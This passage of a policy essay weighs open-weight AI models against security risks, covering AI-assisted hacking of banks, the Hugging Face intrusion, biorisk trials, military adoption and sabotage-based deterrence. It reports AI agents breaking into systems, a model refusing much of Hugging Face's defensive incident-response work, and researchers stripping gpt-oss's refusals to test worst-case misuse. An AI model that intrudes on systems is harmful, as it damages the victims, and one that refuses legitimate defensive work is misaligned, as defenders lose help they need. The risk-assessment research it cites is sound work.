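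Regulation may also have held the banks back, whereas attackers can try a new model without waiting for a rule change. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the authorities are considering loosening network-separation rules so that banks can use more AI in their defences.

The damage was modest by South Korean standards; a 2025 breach at the retailer Coupang affected 33 million users. In *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lee quotes a security professor who says the attackers entered through supporting networks and never reached the banks' core systems, but warns that the attackers may have been testing the banks before a larger attack.

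### Hugging Face and the refusals

The best-known case of an open-weight model helping a defender is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company's AI system detected the intrusion, but its staff had to make sense of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. GLM-5.2 helped after Claude had refused much of the work. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes the company's head of machine learning, who said that trying the closed models had also been slower and more expensive.

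Hugging Face also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data away from outside companies by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It now advises others to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident", according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives similar advice in ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*.

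Few victims could easily do what Hugging Face did. Its business is hosting open models, so it had the skill and hardware to switch quickly, and a commercial reason to publicize the result.

Vetting defenders in advance could solve part of the problem without open weights. Before the break-in, Anthropic had begun a program that lifts some safeguards for security professionals whose work it has checked. A company that had joined before an attack might have got the help it needed from Claude, but it would still have had to send its data to Anthropic.

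Closed OpenAI models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and keeping their weights private did not prevent it. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health portal in June. Open weights are therefore only one way advanced AI can reach a victim's systems.

### The balance in computer security

Wide access probably helps attackers more than defenders at present. The victims in South Korea and in the Cairn campaign had old weaknesses and too few people to deal with them, and many hospitals and small businesses are in the same position. An attacker can use a cheap model against all of them at once, while each has to repair its own systems. But companies that control their own code and can update it quickly, such as Mozilla, may already gain more from it than their attackers do.

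Defenders could well gain more in the long run, because they can remove flaws permanently and check new code before anyone uses it. Whether they do depends more on repairing flaws than on access to better models. Delaying the next open-weight model would give maintainers more time, but many couldn't use the time they had in 2026. Paying people to review and fix flaws would make any future delay more useful.

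### How much AI helps a novice in a laboratory

In biology, a person can know exactly what to do and still fail in the laboratory. A written test of an AI model therefore can't show how much the model would help an untrained attacker.

In a randomized trial, Hong and colleagues directly measured how much AI models help novices with laboratory biology (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). They split 153 novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed a core set of tasks in a real laboratory, compared with about 7% of the internet group. The difference was not significant.

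The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have hindered the novices a little or helped them a lot.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. Only four or five people in each group completed the full set, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It tested novices under study conditions, whereas a terrorist group might include a trained biologist and keep trying for years. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

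### From gpt-oss to the models of 2026

For OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*) assumed a more capable attacker, who had technical expertise and more than a million dollars to spend on compute but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They removed almost all of the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

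In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also did worse than o3 at hacking.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of existing open models. They didn't give the competing models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. They also found that halving some of the biology material in the training data had no clear effect on the model's ability. The research in Bengio and colleagues' report was more encouraging, finding that filtering training data protected models well against harmful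 retraining.

These results depended on comparisons that soon went out of date. OpenAI considered o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. By the time of the gpt-oss paper, OpenAI was already treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

Later ratings are higher still. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold, which concerns existing chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

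A high rating doesn't prove that a novice could build a weapon, because developers sometimes apply one as a precaution. Still, the reassuring result for gpt-oss is a poor guide to what a similar release would do now. Anthropic can filter and monitor the use of Opus 5.5, but the developer of an equally capable open-weight model couldn't do the same.

### Pathogens and countermeasures

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and said biology worried him most. He fears that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence against them would take years even in the best case. He draws a comparison with Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines.

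The timing is unfavourable because infections can grow exponentially while a vaccine is being developed. An outbreak that starts with *N* infections and doubles every *D* weeks reaches *N* × 2^(*t*/*D*) infections after *t* weeks. Starting with 100 infections and doubling every week, it would pass 100 million in 20 weeks. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 48 weeks. A real outbreak would slow down as people stayed at home or became immune, but it could still do enormous damage before a vaccine arrived.

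AI would help defenders too, though perhaps not with the slowest parts of their work. Scientists designed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the genome, but trials and manufacturing took up most of the following months. A model that designed a vaccine in an hour would therefore save little time. Software developers don't face a similar delay, because they can test a fix on a computer and copy it for free.

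The main reply to Amodei is that an attacker needs more than advice. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend DNA screening, which lets sellers refuse to supply dangerous material. Screening works whichever model the attacker uses, and a fairly small number of sellers can protect everyone.

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting good enough advice, a 50% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory. The chance of doing all three is 0.5%. If AI makes good advice certain, that chance rises to 2.5%. If screening then cuts the chance of getting the materials to 5%, the overall chance falls to 0.25%, lower than before AI. But if AI also raises the chance of success in the laboratory to 50%, the overall chance returns to 2.5%. Hong and colleagues' trial is therefore very important, and someone should repeat it with newer models.

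A careless seller can undo the screening that careful sellers do. Other physical barriers apply after a release. Filtered air and the protective equipment that Toner wants governments to stockpile would slow the spread of many airborne diseases. In the example above, measures that stretched the doubling time from one week to two would delay the hundred-millionth infection from week 20 to week 40, close to when the first vaccines might arrive. But the equipment would have to be in place beforehand, and few countries have bought enough for everyone.

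There is little direct evidence so far that AI enables novices to carry out biological attacks, and physical barriers remain a major obstacle. But if a model did give attackers that ability, defenders couldn't offset it by downloading the same model. The case for keeping the most dangerous biological skills out of open-weight models is therefore stronger than the case for keeping out hacking skills. Excluding the biological skills would also affect honest users less, since few people outside specialist laboratories need them.

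## Which states gain and whether the balance becomes more stable

Research on how earlier technologies spread suggests that low-cost AI models will help some weaker states a great deal and others hardly at all. An army with the chips, trained staff and records to use a model for intelligence work will gain more from it than an army that uses the same model to write memos.

### Cost, organization and adoption

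In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) argues that a state or armed group can adopt a new way of fighting only if it has the money to buy or build the technology and can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this *adoption-capacity theory*.

Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it mainly wanted the planes as spotters for them, according to Horowitz (2018) in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which changed naval warfare. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy them and failed.

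Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required little reorganization, so they widened the gap between major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing required a lot of reorganization, which is how Horowitz explains why al-Qaeda adopted it while older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not, according to Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF think a group's size would be a better measure of its flexibility than its age, which Horowitz uses.

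In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity, most benefits the country that spreads it across the most industries, even if another country invented it. Germany had the leading chemists of the late 19th century, but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes across its industries. Ding credits training systems that give many ordinary engineers the necessary skills.

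In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), several scholars debate Ding's theory. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that the gains may take decades to appear. David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States in the 1990s largely because it had far fewer people. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's, while China's is now about 65%.

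A simple example shows what the two theories imply when models are cheap but chips, skilled staff, data and good institutions are not. Suppose that

benefit = model quality × share of useful tasks that a state gives to AI.

In a simple example, a state's benefit from AI is the quality of the best model available to it multiplied by the share of suitable tasks for which it can use AI. Open weights raise that quality from 20 to 80 for two states, on a scale where the frontier is 100. The first state can use AI for 50% of suitable tasks, so its benefit rises from 10 to 40. The second can use it for only 5%, so its benefit rises from 1 to 4. Both benefits quadruple, but the difference between them grows from 9 to 36. A third state that has the frontier model but uses it for only 30% of tasks gets a benefit of 30, less than the first state.

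Cheap models should therefore help most where a good model was the only thing missing.

### What the Chinese and American armies do with AI

Horowitz expects militaries to adopt AI easily when it fits their existing work, such as sorting drone footage. Replacing crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would be harder, because it would threaten the status of the pilots who run air forces.

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has the most documented interest in low-cost models, though little of the evidence concerns actual use. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models in non-combat roles, according to FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). A leading engineer at a state aircraft design institute also said his team was using DeepSeek in its research. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*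 describes the PLA's use of DeepSeek for intelligence as likely, but bases this on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a system.

Purchase requests are more common. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports dozens that named DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. DroneXL (2025) gives a lower count of a dozen for 2025. That count also comes from the Jamestown Foundation, which published Cheung and Lau's article. Only one request named Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters couldn't verify all of the requests, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*.

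*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes requests from some units. One request was for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Another was for a hacking practice range with "intelligent attack" functions, and a third was for a system to control groups of unmanned vehicles. The requests show what the units hoped to buy, but not whether the systems were delivered or worked.

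The boldest claims appear in research papers. Some PLA-linked researchers think DeepSeek's models are small enough to run on drones. But experts at an army academy considered DeepSeek's R1 too large for small vehicles. They thought V3 was more suitable, but warned that it sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau call the PLA's adoption "nascent".

Closed models can also contribute to a rival's military research. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

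The PLA benefits from a large commercial sector. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that nearly three-quarters of 338 suppliers of military AI had no declared state ownership. But cheap models don't remove the need for good hardware. One PLA laboratory wanted sixteen of Nvidia's export-controlled H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research.

The PLA's organization may be a bigger obstacle. China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and hope AI will make up for the army's lack of combat experience, according to research summarized in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. This hope gives them a strong reason to buy AI, but their distrust may make them reluctant to let officers reorganize the PLA around it.

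The best-known American military uses of AI involve a closed frontier model. *Inside the US's AI plans for defence and future warfare* (Euronews, 2026) cites American media reports that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and in preparing an operation against Iran's supreme leader. It is unclear how much the model contributed to either.

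Most American military use is probably more routine. MPost's *US War Department Partners With SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, And Other AI Firms* reports that over 1.3 million personnel sent tens of millions of prompts to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, in five months. Even 90 million prompts would average about three per user per week. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some users praised the platform for writing memos and making slides but doubted that it made the military more effective.

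So far this fits Horowitz's theory. Both armies have found it easy to add AI to office work and research, and neither has clearly built a new way of fighting around language models.

### Adoption in the two economies

Ding judged in 2024 that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because it had more people with software skills and its businesses adopted digital tools more widely. That assessment came before DeepSeek's R1 and the other strong Chinese open models.

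Luong argues that these models help China by making AI cheap to use in factories, robots and laboratories. Those uses produce specialized data that American developers can't easily get and that could improve later Chinese systems. China could then gain economically while its models stayed behind on general tests.

Ding's theory would allow for this if Chinese factories adopted AI faster than American ones. But American companies can download the same models, as Airbnb has done with Qwen, so any lasting Chinese advantage would have to come from China's factories and workers and their data. Productivity figures could eventually show whether that advantage exists, but Drezner's point about long delays suggests governments will have to choose their policies before then.

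### Middle powers, poorer states and armed groups

Horowitz expects AI to appeal to rich countries with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, because their armies struggle to recruit and could replace some people with machines. Open weights make this easier because these countries don't have to pay to train a model.

Hendrycks and colleagues are less optimistic about such countries. They expect national power to depend increasingly on how many advanced chips a country has, because more chips can run more automated workers. Both views could be right about different uses. A navy could analyze its sonar recordings with a few servers, while a country that wanted AI to do much of its office work would need an enormous number of chips.

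Limited computing power is a bigger problem for poorer states. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Small countries can therefore use AI much more cheaply, but Gomes points out that lower prices don't give them the ability to train their own models.

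The industrial revolution shows how much unequal adoption of technology can shift power between states. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output, and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%, according to CNAS (2021). Europeans turned this advantage into military power, and by 1914 they occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. AI may spread more evenly because governments can download finished models, though they still need reliable electricity and experienced engineers to use them.

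Armed groups need much less of either. A person or small team can use a cheap model for hacking without reorganizing, as in the Cairn campaign. A coordinated drone attack, however, would require equipment, training and people to maintain the drones. If suicide bombing is a guide, new groups will change their methods sooner than old ones with many layers of command.

There is little public evidence so far that insurgents or terrorists rely on open-weight models in their operations. The best-documented non-state attackers look more like ordinary criminals, such as those who broke into South Korean financial firms.

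### How middle powers can protect their access

Leicht expects access to frontier models to become scarce, and suggests that American allies offer American companies cheap electricity or good terms for data centres in return for guaranteed permanent access to the companies' best models.

The data centre helps the host country enforce the bargain. If a company spent $10 billion on a site in Canada and then broke its promise, Canada could cut off the power and leave the equipment idle. The company would therefore have a strong reason to lobby against any US government order to break the promise.

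This works better against a company that wants to sell its scarce computing power to someone else than against a government that believes it faces an emergency. The June 2026 order took effect before lobbying could have made much difference. Cutting the power would also hurt Canadian customers who used the site. Leicht warns that developers may refuse to put their best models in countries where thieves could easily steal the weights.

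Several countries could instead pay for a shared model. If a competitive model cost $2 billion a year, ten countries could each pay $200 million for something none of them would fund alone. The model wouldn't need to match the world's best to be a useful substitute if the countries lost access to foreign ones. Leicht doubts that middle powers can build their own frontier systems today, but wants them to keep some ability to build models.

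A shared project would still need chips, and the United States could restrict their export. Its members would also have to agree on who controls the data centre and whether their armies can use the model. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an international consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, has attracted less interest from policymakers than a single national project.

Building on existing open weights is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, and Japan and Singapore have already funded models based on Chinese ones. Improvements would still depend on new releases, however, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) cautions that the Chinese government's support for open models may not continue.

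| Strategy | What it protects against best | What remains a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting data centres in return for access | A developer rationing its newest models | An urgent order from the developer's government |
| Paying for a shared model | The United States and China both withholding new models | Chip controls, rising costs and disputes between members |
| Building on open weights | The loss of a service the country already uses | An end to new releases, hidden flaws and chip shortages |

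A rich middle power could host data centres in exchange for access to the newest models, and keep an open model ready in case the deal fails. Many poorer states can afford only the open model.

### Whether a small gap calms a race

Trinkunas and Lin's *Introduction* (2026) to a set of articles on new technologies defines *strategic stability* as when rivals deter each other and have no rational reason to escalate to using nuclear weapons. A small gap in AI between rivals could support this stability if it assured each side that the other couldn't gain a decisive lead. Horowitz argued in 2018 that being first brings less advantage when others can adopt a technology quickly.

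But a small gap between developers also makes it easier to win by being careless. Three months of safety tests would erase a one-month lead but not a one-year lead.

These effects pull in opposite directions. Suppose that a country can skip three months of tests to improve its chance of finishing first. Being first is worth 100 if the lead lasts for years, but only 10 if rivals catch up within months. The expected gain from skipping the tests is the increase in the chance of winning times the value of winning:

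| Position | Change in the chance of finishing first | Gain if the lead lasts for years | Gain if rivals soon catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | From 50% to 80% | 30 | 3 |
| Comfortable lead | From 95% to 99% | 4 | 0.4 |

A close race is most dangerous when governments think the winner will stay ahead. If they expect rivals to catch up soon, they have little reason to take risks, even when the race is close.

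The four-month lag of recent open models supports the calmer view, but that view may not hold if AI takes over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace, and the first country to automate AI research might stay ahead.

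They fear that officials who believed this would accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of the AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. If three countries each took an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 27%.

Specialists disagree about the main danger. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether it comes from the race to build AI as capable as people or from the uncertain period before anyone has it. They conclude that traditional arms control is poorly suited to this technology, and one alternative they suggest is an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones.

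### More actors and more mistakes

The number of pairs of states that could come into conflict grows faster than the number of capable states. Three states form three pairs, while ten form 45. Most of those pairs will never come close to war. A government in a crisis may also blame the wrong attacker when many states and gangs can carry out the same cyberattack.

Errors involving nuclear weapons would be the most serious. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated it as a malfunction. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) worries that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to dismiss a similar false warning. AI could also help armies track an enemy's missile launchers and submarines, which might tempt the enemy to fire first in a crisis for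 fear of losing them.

Horowitz also gives reasons why this might not happen. Armies test their systems carefully, leaders want to control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and US policy in 2022 required human involvement in such decisions. He thinks the risk depends mainly on how confident a state is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, because confident states have little reason to hand dangerous decisions to machines.

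Cheap AI may be most dangerous in a nuclear state with a small, vulnerable arsenal, because such a state has the strongest reason to automate its attack warning systems. Its rivals would find it harder to exploit cheap models, because tracking submarines also requires expensive sensors and ships.

Horowitz recommends agreements that reduce the chance of accidents without requiring rivals to disarm. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI. Horowitz also suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped American and Soviet ships avoid clashes at sea.

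### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, even without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

A threatened country would start by spying. It could then secretly disrupt training, openly hack the data centre or its power supply, and in the worst case bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the target couldn't reliably prevent this. Building a huge data centre underground could take three to five times as long, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it.

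*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects, is unlikely to stay stable unless governments work to maintain it. It recommends that they make clear how they would escalate, keep large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. It also recommends keeping large numbers of chips from rogue regimes that might not respond rationally to threats.

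A serious objection to MAIM is that a government has to guess what a rival's unfinished model will be able to do, and then decide whether to attack first. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, threatens punishment for an attack that everyone would notice. Horowitz describes a stable situation as one in which neither side feels pressure to attack first.

Supporters can reply that the threat should stop a country from starting such a project, and that a little secret sabotage is better than a war. But secret sabotage may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which would help hide an attack. A developer that mistook sabotage for a software bug would fix the problem and carry on.

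A small gap between rivals makes MAIM harder to apply. If several developers in each country are only months apart, disabling one data centre won't hold a country back for long. Sabotage also can't remove a model that people have already downloaded.

Cheap hacking tools could also make the threat less stable, because they give more groups the means to attack a data centre. If a gang damaged an American training run during a dispute over Taiwan, Washington might blame Beijing and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend developing more cyberattacks against AI projects, but those would not prevent this mistake. Inspections and a reliable way to share evidence about an attack would be more useful.
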